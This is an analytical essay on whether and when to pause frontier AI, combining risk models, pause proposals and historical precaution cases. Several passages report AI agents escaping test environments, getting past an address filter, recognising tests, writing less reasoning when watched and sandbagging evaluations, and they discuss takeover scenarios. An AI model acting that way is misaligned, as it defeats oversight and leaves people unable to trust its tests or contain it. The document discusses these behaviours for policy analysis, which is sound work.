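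Handing AI research to AI systems is harder to classify. People could in principle take the work back at any time, but they would need staff who still understood the code and the experiments, and that becomes less likely the longer the systems have done the work. If a model had passed a hidden flaw to its successors, the developer might have to go back to the last version that people had built and checked themselves, and give up everything since. Reversal therefore becomes harder with time and as competitors gain ground. Researchers disagree about how soon AI systems could take over this work. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. About a quarter thought that AI systems could already improve themselves with little human help, and 35 percent thought this was between three and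 25 years away. Asked about the next five years, 30 percent found it very plausible that such a system would be a major risk to humanity, and 8 percent found it not at all plausible.

Losses of human control over AI vary in how reversible they are. The July attack was brief and limited, and OpenAI could invite outside investigators afterwards to reconstruct what the agents had done. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian press report, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of escaped models could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People might still recover from that by cleaning or replacing the machines, at enormous expense. The safety researcher Paul Christiano had something worse in mind when he said he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control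 in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. If AI systems could permanently prevent people from correcting them, people could no longer reverse the loss of control, and it would end later choice as extinction would.

| Activity or outcome | What undoing it would take | Are the odds of catastrophe unknown and the step irreversible? |
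|---|---|---|
| Training and testing inside the company | Stopping the run and deleting the weights | Only if someone could steal the weights or the system could escape |
| Service over an interface the developer controls | Cutting off access | Odds unknown, but the step is reversible; the harm may not be |
| Publishing weights | Deleting every copy in the world | Yes, if developers cannot rule out dangerous capabilities |
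| Theft of weights | Finding and deleting the thieves' copies | Yes, for the same models |
| Handing AI research to AI systems | People relearning the work, perhaps from an older model | Odds unknown; harder to reverse the longer it lasts |
| Permanent loss of human control | Nothing people could do | Yes, but this is an outcome and nobody's decision |

Of the decisions a regulator could limit, publishing the weights of the most capable models most clearly carries risks that are both unquantified and irreversible. The published weights of a small model that people have used for years also cannot be recalled, but the model's abilities are well known, so an unusually strict limit on it would need some other justification.

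Whether training a frontier model is irreversible depends on security. If a developer could show that nobody would steal the weights and that the model could not act outside the test environment, it could stop training and delete the model at any point, and the argument from irreversibility would be much weaker. Otherwise, training is already a partly irreversible step, taken before the developer has decided whether to release the model.

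## What waiting would teach about frontier AI, and who can wait

A developer or government gains from delaying frontier AI only if the delay brings information it can use and it can hold back until that information arrives. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls the ability to learn how dangerous a system is "risk evaluation" and the ability to hold back "capability restraint". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists them beside "safety progress", the ability to build stronger systems safely. Safety progress matters because research during a delay may make a system less dangerous as well as show how dangerous it is.

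### Time, research and stronger models

From the passage of time alone, people learn mostly about models already in use, as users report failures, criminals find new uses, and investigators work out what went wrong. Fortune reported that METR and other outside groups published their reports on the July attack on Hugging Face on August 26, about six weeks after it ended. The groups would have needed that time whether or not anyone had paused. A developer that only waits for such reports learns little about a model it has not trained yet.

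Safety research done during the wait can teach more, because researchers choose what to study. They work on making models pursue the goals their developers intended, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them for dangerous behaviour. It is uncertain how far the results apply to stronger models.

Some facts can be learned only by building the stronger model. Training a model and testing it before release is a kind of pilot, and it carries the risks of theft and escape already described. With frontier AI, therefore, some learning comes from waiting, as Acemoglu and Lensman assumed, and some comes from use, as Gans assumed. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in TIME in October 2026 that the key answers will come too late. If so, a regulator that waits for the evidence before restricting anything will act after the dangerous step.

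### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, and these pauses are the best available evidence of what developers can learn from pausing for a few weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on models it meant to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, attributes the delay to Astra's hacking ability and says that OpenAI used the time to tighten its security and run more safety tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

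OpenAI restarted its large run on August 28 and began releasing Astra to selected customers on September 3. On September 20, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause on all other training and testing of its most capable models, and on running them with access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would wait until it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

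The summer pauses lasted weeks, and the companies mostly used them to repair security and containment. A short delay can be enough for such repairs because they have a clear target. The repairs didn't prevent another escape three weeks after the restart, although there might have been more without the pause. There is much less sign that the companies learned whether their models were safe to release. Rodriguez reports that the outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

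In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. This is close to a textbook use of quasi-option value. OpenAI still held the weights, so it could act on test results that would have been much less useful after a release. But it had to build the model to get those results. If OpenAI had waited before training the model, it would have avoided the risk of theft or escape but would not have known about the fault.

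### Tests that models can recognise

Waiting for test results is worth less if the tests are unreliable. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell that it was being tested about half the time. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour may show only how it acts when someone is checking. Researchers also read a model's chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, but Astra wrote much less of its reasoning down when told that someone was reading. Other models have deliberately done badly on tests after working out that a high score would prevent their deployment. So tests can understate both what a model can do and how badly it is inclined to behave.

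The running example, a technology with a 0.1 chance of causing a loss L, shows how much this could matter. When waiting was sure to reveal whether it was harmful, the limit on L was 90, against 180 for an old technology. Suppose instead that testing exposes a harmful model with probability c and never condemns a harmless one. A harmful model that passes will still do its damage, so waiting, testing and then deploying whatever passes is worth

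9 − 0.1(1 − c)L

Deploying now is worth 18 − 0.1L, so the limit is 90/c as long as c is at least one half. The limit is 120 if testing catches three quarters of harmful models and 180 if it catches half, at which point the novelty premium disappears. Waiting for tests that miss half the harmful models is never worth giving up a period's benefits, and if L is above 180 the regulator should refuse even a model that passes.

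A harmful model that recognises half of its tests, and behaves well in those, has a c of one half in a single test. If recognition were random each time, ten tests would expose almost every such model. Repetition would not help if the model always recognised the tests that mattered, perhaps because realistic chances to do serious harm are hard to fake. Recognising a test is not evidence of bad intent, and Astra might behave the same way whether or not it recognises one, but a test it recognises can't show whether it does.

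This result makes waiting look less useful, but it does not make the model safer. A developer relying on such tests therefore has to refuse based on its first estimate or use the delay to improve the tests.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

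A more detailed set of proposals comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its four options for slowing a leading developer are:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, 70 and 25 percent in its example
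- a rule that AI research may use only models at least nine months old
- a cap on the risk of existential catastrophe that each company may run, 1 percent a month in its example, with outside assessors judging the risk

Both Amodei and the AI Futures Project assume that the extra time would make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out how productive safety research would have to be for that to be true. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling and not to delay any level of capability by more than a set number of months. This deadline represents pressure from a rival that would take the lead if the delay were longer.

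### How much a year of safety research might buy

Gan's scenario covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. The danger is a permanent loss of human control. The chance per month that this happens, if it has not happened yet, is the hazard:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The function h is the danger of operating a model that capable, and k is the danger of each further step in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, measured so that adding ln 2, about 0.69, halves the hazard.

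The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Developing at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.
2. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of government caps on risk would cut this to about 40 percent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual 5 percent of computing power. For the numbers to fit, each month of this research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.
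3. Putting all computing power into safety research is assumed to make learning 2.74 times as fast. One halving of the hazard then takes 2.9 months.
4. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard 57 times the ceiling, which is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Bringing it down takes 5.8 halvings, or 17.2 months.
5. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18 months at full speed and the 12 months that the deadline allows.

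So if safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as assumed, no rule can fulfill both promises. The true threshold is higher, because this calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model.

One policy that would work relies on computing power doubling every six months, as it does in the scenario. The developer spends 12 months on safety research alone. It can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and give the rest to safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Comparing that with the often-quoted 75 percent slightly understates the policy's benefit, because 75 percent is the chance at full speed when research is as productive as assumed. At that productivity, the policy reduces the chance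 to 2 percent. Customers would receive nothing for 30 months, losing 13 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have had over five years.

The 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent and the 12 months of delay are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, and Gan writes that the results show only what those judgments imply. The 2.9 months is derived from the belief that a year's delay would nearly halve the risk, so it cannot be evidence for that belief. The thresholds stay the same if the full-speed risk is instead 25, 10 or 5 percent, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of losing control. If it did nothing, slowing down could be harmful, because people would live longer with dangerous models and gain no protection. The minimum shares of computing power would then raise the chance of catastrophe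 by 5.4 percentage points. The rule about older models would raise it by 16.8 points if the lag were 21 months instead of nine, which uses up the 12 months of allowed delay.

The model is more persuasive about timing. Suppose a developer pauses briefly and then carries on as before. Each month of the pause changes the total hazard by

m × A − w

where m is the share of later hazard that a month's research removes, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the danger of the current model. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, a saving of about 0.117. It shrinks as the models improve and turns negative in month 15.9, when the current model is already dangerous and little hazard lies ahead. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months or so. A developer that plans to race ahead and pause at the brink may therefore find that it has left the pause too late.

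The best date to start a pause changes if research on weak models teaches little about strong ones. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what people learn early on goes out of date, the best start for a year-long pause is month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. That gain of three percentage points is small next to the harm of missing the date. *AI pause the case for ASAP* makes a related argument against saving a pause for later, that nobody can stop at the precise moment they judge right and that one pause would make another more likely.

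Delay helps in this model mostly by lowering the hazard, not through quasi-option value, because the regulator fixes its rule in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo similarly allowed a bad technology to become good over time. But if the regulator could first establish that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, the smallest loss to customers under a policy of this kind would be 4.1 percent of five years' services instead of 13 percent. Studying how well safety research works could therefore be worth a good deal before anyone decides how long to pause.

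Developers can also gain some safety without waiting. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while keeping every capability on schedule. Customers lose about two months' worth of services, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Only the further reduction in risk from slower development should count in favour of delay.

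### When a rival may act first

The value of waiting calculated so far belongs to someone who can wait without losing the choice. Suppose that while one government waits, a rival deploys the technology with probability r, and that the harm, if there is any, falls on everyone and happens only once. With L at 100, waiting is worth 9 − 10r and deploying is still worth 8, so waiting is better only if r is below 0.1. In general the limits become:

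| Chance that a rival goes first | Limit for the new technology | Limit for the old technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.25 | 120 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 1,800 |

A rival weakens the case for restraint for both old and new technologies, but the new technology's limit is still half the old one's. People who say that competition makes caution pointless are objecting to strict limits in general, and their objection doesn't change the novelty premium.

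Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Each policy makes sense for the company that adopts it, but together they mean that only a company well ahead of the others would stop, and that one careless release could loosen the limits at other companies.

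*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where each team can go faster by taking less care. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams, and can grow when the teams know more about one another's progress. Rodriguez adds that automated research would put a company that pauses at a greater disadvantage. If a competitor's AI systems can do all the work of AI research, a company that pauses for a month could lose several months of progress relative to that competitor.

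It is uncertain how long a leader could pause before a rival caught up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, because copying is easier than working at the frontier, but only for a while. In a forum exchange that Abu Baker (2026) began in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a commenter noted that a Chinese model released on October 23 had matched a score that an American model first passed in April. Abu Baker concluded that American companies could slow down for a month without losing the lead. One model's score on one index is thin evidence, though it agrees with the project's estimate. The economics writer Decker (2026) argues against a pause in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He says that a lead allows a company to put resources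 into safety, so if the leaders paused, trailing firms would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

His argument works best against a pause that continues whatever other companies do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. In the example, the company would be trying to lower r, and failure would set it back only briefly. Irving concedes that the plan is harder than it sounds, since the company must judge from ambiguous evidence whether others are following.

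The blogger Scott Alexander supports a worldwide AI pause but opposes urging companies to stop alone. According to Zvi's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander fears that if the most safety-minded companies and employees leave the race and a worldwide pause never comes, the least careful people will be left building AI. Zvi replies that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Their disagreement depends largely on how likely a worldwide pause is and how much difference careful companies make without one.

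An agreement between governments could remove the problem, but it would weaken over time. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* calls for the United States and China to pause frontier research together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this plan, in which the pause would run from 2035 to 2040 and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Computing power would keep growing even if both sides complied. If it doubled every six months, then after a year a secret project using a fixed share of a country's chips could do the same training in about a quarter of the time. Each side would have less and less time to notice a violation and respond.

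### Waiting before or after building the model

A developer can wait before or after it trains a dangerous model. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) favours waiting near the end of development. He considers only the interests of people alive today, nearly all of whom will die of ageing or disease without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Superintelligence might let them live much longer, but it might also kill everyone.

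Bostrom compares about 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence with about 1,400 if it is built and goes well. The second figure is roughly how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of healthy young adults. On these figures, building superintelligence increases expected lifespan as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. But this threshold applies to a choice between building now and never building. A regulator considering a delay needs to compare the risk that the delay would remove with the deaths that would occur during it.

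That comparison favors caution far more. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile, on Bostrom's assumptions, if it cuts that chance by at least about 0.6 percentage points. The year-long pause at the start of Gan's scenario cuts it by 60 points. If safety research were anywhere near as productive as the scenario assumes, even someone who cares only about people alive today would choose that pause.

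Bostrom also varied how much people discount the future, how good the longer lives would be and how much extra years are worth. In many of these cases, the best plan was to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, so that safety researchers could work on the actual system. He warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, partly because unused computing power might build up and make progress very fast once the pause ended.

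Paul Christiano objects to waiting at that point. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) summarises an interview in which he expected that if developers built a very powerful system and then delayed its release, the system or the methods for building it would probably leak or be stolen. He wants developers to pause advances in AI methods until their security and safety work are ready. Researchers would learn more from Bostrom's late pause if stronger models make better research subjects, but Christiano's early pause is safer if companies cannot guard what they build. After a summer in which test agents broke out of their environments, Christiano's worry looks better founded for now.

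There may be little time left for an early pause. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) takes a November METR report on how far Anthropic has automated its research as strong evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. He thinks that in many scenarios where the leading company fails to solve the safety problem, a pause or much slower progress will be needed within 6 to 12 months.

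### A ten-year pause built into chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a much longer pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Governments would register and monitor the old chips until the new ones replaced them. People could keep using the AI they have while training stopped for perhaps ten years.

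The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the machines that print them, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. Large training runs are also hard to hide. Fithian estimated that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. To hide a run of that size, a developer would have to convince inspectors for months that the chips were being used for something else.

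This design solves part of the problem with ordinary agreements, because the stock of chips that could train a model would shrink during the pause instead of growing. It does not stop progress in training methods. Three of the people who proposed it concede in Mint that cheating could become easier to hide as training grows more efficient, that the pause may fail without a thorough count of existing chips, and that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists. Both the United States and China would have to want the pause, and the tools to verify it are still in development. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has advised the US government, is more doubtful. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he told Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the two presidents to negotiate only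 after a deadly AI disaster, and thinks nobody could yet verify that China had stopped.

In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate even when no computing power goes to safety research. Ten years would still give about seven halvings of the hazard, more than the 5.8 needed. But researchers would spend those years studying models that stayed roughly the same, and what they learned might not transfer to much stronger ones. The authors suggest "scientific preserves", with international oversight, where researchers could still use training chips openly.

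At today's death rates, about 7 percent of the people now living would die during a ten-year delay. Someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent should support the delay only if it cuts that chance to below about 14 percent. Someone who puts it at 5 percent should oppose the delay even if it would remove the risk entirely. Counting future generations reverses this, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later lives, while a ten-year delay would postpone the benefits for most of them.

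### Whether a pause could end

The argument so far has assumed that a regulator who waits can still deploy later. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, denies this for AI. The post argues that recent progress has depended on a huge rise in investment, which is sustained by its own momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, markets would panic and the money would be hard to bring back, leaving only the slow improvement in chips. A pause now would therefore probably lead to an AI winter, a long period of little funding and progress, and perhaps mean that superintelligence is never built. wolajacy considers that outcome worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without superintelligence everyone now alive would die anyway.

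Twenty days earlier on the same forum, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, had taken the other side in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She thought a stop was unlikely to last for an extremely long time. If the technology is as good as its supporters think, she argued, people will hardly forget about it. She compared fearing a pause to refusing water while on fire in case you can never get warm again. She thought the harm from regulating too much was tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little.

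The example shows why the chance of never restarting matters so much. Call it s, and let B be the second-period benefit of a harmless technology. Waiting is worth 0.9B(1 − s), and deploying now is worth 0.9(10 + B) − 0.1L, so the regulator should wait only if

0.1L > 9 + 0.9sB

If s is zero, B drops out, so large later benefits are no reason to skip a short wait. This is Bernanke's bad news principle. If s is above zero, the limit on L rises with B. With s at 0.1, the limit is 99 when B is 10 and 990 when B is 1,000. If the possible harm and the later benefits are enormous and equally large, the 9 hardly matters, and the regulator should wait only if s is below one ninth.

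So Grace and wolajacy disagree about a number on which the answer depends, and neither offers much evidence for it. The investment argument is a good reason to expect a slow restart but a weaker reason to expect none, since better chips would gradually make training cheap again and the ideas would survive. A slow restart loses lives on Bostrom's reckoning, but a regulator can weigh that loss against the risk removed. A pause could also last because governments allow training to resume only when developers prove it safe, a possibility Grace's reply does not cover. Present tests could not prove that, so the rule might keep the pause in force for decades. If the pause lapsed after a fixed period unless governments voted to renew it, s would be lower, though a rival that knew the date could prepare for it.

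## Whether the arguments would condemn every new technology

The arguments for slowing frontier AI are general, so a critic can apply them to past technologies. Nobody knew the odds of harm when railways, vaccines and mobile phones were new. Waiting would have taught people something about each, and some of the possible harm was permanent. The critic concludes that if the arguments would have blocked technologies that people now judge good, something in them must be wrong.

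### What the objection has to show

The objection has three steps:

1. If the three arguments are sound, regulators who knew only what people knew at the time should have refused or delayed a certain technology.
2. Refusing or delaying it would have been wrong.
3. So at least one of the arguments is unsound.

A decision to limit a technology can be wrong because the outcome would have been worse, which people know only in hindsight, or because the decision was bad on the evidence available. The arguments are meant to guide people who cannot see the future, so a bad outcome alone does not refute them. A person who turns down a bet at poor odds decides well even if the bet would have won.

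Suppose a regulator faces fifty new technologies like the one in the running example, each with a 0.1 chance of being harmful and a possible loss of 100, and waits for research on all of them. On average, 45 are harmless, and delaying them loses a period's benefit of 10 each, or 450 in all. The other five would have caused losses of 500. A critic could correctly list 45 technologies that the regulator delayed unnecessarily, yet the policy would leave society 50 better off on average.

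A long enough list could still show that the regulator was too pessimistic. If none of the fifty turned out to be harmful, the estimate of 0.1 was probably too high, because at that rate there is only about a 0.5 percent chance that all fifty would be harmless. But the list has to include every technology the arguments would have applied to, because a list of technologies that people now judge good contains no failures, however dangerous new technologies are in general.

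A broader version of the objection is that the premises hold for every new technology. They do in a weak sense, but whether they justify stricter limits also depends on the size of the possible loss. If a technology would yield a gain of 20 and could cause a loss of at most 5, deploying it is worthwhile unless the chance of harm is above 80 percent. Even the worst-case rule allows deployment unless the evidence is consistent with a probability that high, and the prospect of learning justifies a delay only once the possible loss reaches 90. Most new products could not plausibly cause losses several times as large as their benefits.

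### Precaution against acting and against doing nothing

Sunstein raises a different objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, that they forbid both action and inaction. If regulators must prevent any activity that might do serious harm, they must block a new pesticide because it might cause cancer, but they must also allow it because crop losses without it might cause hunger.

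The risk analyst John Graham applies the charge to nuclear power. He argues, as Hansen and Tickner describe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, that precaution halted the building of American reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This left the country dependent on fossil fuels, in his view, and people then invoked precaution against those too. Hansen and Tickner reply that money had more to do with the halt, since utilities had ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978, before the accident.

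A measure between a ban and inaction can also remove the dilemma. In the late 1970s American officials learned that nitrites, which preserve cured meat, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. A ban would have raised the risk of botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead lowered the permitted level and required manufacturers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. The average amount of nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level.

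Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, thinks the charge rests on a misreading of the principle. He uses the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. On his reading, the principle applies equally to every option, including doing nothing, and requires officials to examine them all more carefully. This avoids the contradiction, but officials cannot choose between the options using the principle alone, and Stirling accepts that they need more detailed methods for that.

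The arguments for a novelty premium guide the choice between adopting a new technology and refusing it. The value of waiting is net of what a delay gives up, and the worst-case rule ranks two options even when both are ambiguous. The ruin argument, however, gives no answer when both acting and refusing carry a chance of infinite loss.

### Recombinant DNA and the pause letter

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and another would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria copy. The researchers feared that modified bacteria might escape and spread. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed that most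 of the work could resume under containment. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that matched the containment to the suspected hazard. The institutes relaxed the rules within a few years, as evidence accumulated that the risks were much smaller than feared.

All three arguments would have supported the pause. Nobody knew the odds of harm, a conference and some experiments could improve the estimate, and nobody could recall an organism that had escaped and was multiplying. The arguments would not have supported a lasting ban, because scientists later learned more about the risks. The pause affected only some experiments and lasted about seven months, and the first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, reached patients in 1982. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, later thought the restrictions had been needless. He may have been right, but the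 scientists of 1974 did not have the evidence he had later.

The 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI training is a weaker case. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 27,000 people had signed it by early May. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called it "a terrible idea", according to Fortune (2023). The law professor Urs Gasser argued in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023) that the letter deflected attention from more important questions.

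The letter's signatories wanted a pause so that laboratories and outside experts could write shared safety protocols, and governments could set up regulators, audits and liability rules. They did not ask for it to find out whether stronger models were dangerous, although people often describe the letter as a request for time to learn. They argued that AI could become safer with time, which may be a good reason to wait but is different from quasi-option value. They also wanted the protocols to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". If that was the condition for resuming, six months was only a minimum, and nobody had shown that such proof was possible.

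The value of learning alone would have supported only a small premium. If six months had a one-in-ten chance of settling whether the technology in the running example was harmful, the limit on L would fall from 180 to 171. Humanity has not lost control of civilisation to AI since 2023, but this is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose someone in 2023 thought it equally likely that the chance of such a catastrophe by late 2026 was 1 percent or 10 percent. Seeing no catastrophe should lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50 percent to about 48.

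### Harms that people noticed late

The histories of other technologies suggest that regulators should have been stricter. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a set of cases in which officials had acted too late, including the mad cow disease epidemic and the damage to the ozone layer from CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals (European Environment Agency, *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making*, 2002).

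The arguments would have given good reason to limit asbestos early. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 or ban asbestos completely until 1999. The sharp fibres could plausibly have caused the harm, and comparing deaths among asbestos workers and others could have measured it. The lung damage was permanent, but a factory could have dropped its dust controls if the fear had proved groundless.

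CFCs are a harder case. Manufacturers introduced them around 1930 as refrigerants that were neither toxic nor flammable, unlike several of those they replaced. Nobody then had reason to suspect that they would harm the ozone layer, so a regulator following the arguments would have approved them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drifted into the stratosphere, broke apart in sunlight and released chlorine that destroyed ozone. From then on, the arguments supported a limit, because CFCs last for decades in the air, scientists could test the theory, and spray cans could use other gases. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and governments agreed on international limits in 1987.

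So the arguments can fail to justify limits on a technology whose harm nobody has imagined. A rule strict enough to stop CFCs in 1930 would also have stopped nearly every other new chemical, and people would have kept using the toxic refrigerants that CFCs replaced.

### Counting the false alarms

In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often regulators act against risks that turn out not to be real. They defined a regulatory false alarm as a case in which officials took measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the activity did not pose it. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, pressure groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called false alarms. They checked each case against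 reviews by international bodies. If there were none, they used reviews by national agencies, and if there were none of those either, they used journal articles.

| Hansen and Tickner's finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The science was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Officials never regulated the activity | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
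| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not stop officials from taking justified precautions. Their counts show that the critics' lists of false alarms were poor. One list included asbestos in schools, for example, which they classed as a real risk. But the study cannot show that false alarms are rare.

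One reason is that most of the cases came from a few critics' books, and critics write about alarms that became public. If strict rules discourage a company from developing a good drug, nobody may know that the alarm was false. The late-noticed hazards in the agency's volumes are also hand-picked, so comparing the two groups does not show how common either mistake is. Hansen and Tickner also did not count how many precautionary measures had been justified, which is necessary for calculating the rate of false alarms.

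The definition of a false alarm also keeps the count down. A case counts only once scientists are fairly confident that there was no harm, so a needless rule on a poorly studied substance goes into the unsettled group. If officials had regulated half of the activities in that group and those proved harmless, there would be 20 false alarms instead of four. The definition also excludes rules that are much too strict for a real but small risk. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so others could check it.

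Only two of the four false alarms involved limits on a technology. American officials required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and were slow to allow manufacturers to kill germs in food with radiation. In the other two cases, officials acted too eagerly. After Southern corn leaf blight destroyed crops, the US government encouraged farmers to plant more corn in 1971 in case the blight returned as severely. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population.

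The swine flu epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme over a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million others. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, which would have kept the choice open, as the argument for waiting recommends. But officials feared that they could not then distribute it quickly enough.

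Hansen and Tickner say that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong, because the science of the time suggested that millions might die. But the evidence available then also included two small studies suggesting that the virus was mild. In one, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. Judging a decision by what people knew at the time can therefore count against officials as well as excuse them.

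### Four conditions

The arguments would not apply to every new technology if they were limited to cases where there is a plausible mechanism of harm, information is due within a stated time, the harm would outlast any correction, and people could reverse the restraint.

Without a plausible mechanism, anyone can imagine a disaster that the technology might cause, and also one that it might prevent. A regulator using the worst-case rule would then have to allow for almost any probability of harm and would refuse almost everything. With a mechanism, researchers also know what to study, as they did with CFCs in 1974. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, recommends that governments regulate particular uses of AI rather than AI in general. The need for a plausible mechanism partly supports this recommendation, because mechanisms of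 harm are easier to identify for particular uses. But some of the mechanisms proposed for frontier AI, such as helping people build weapons, involve a model's general abilities.

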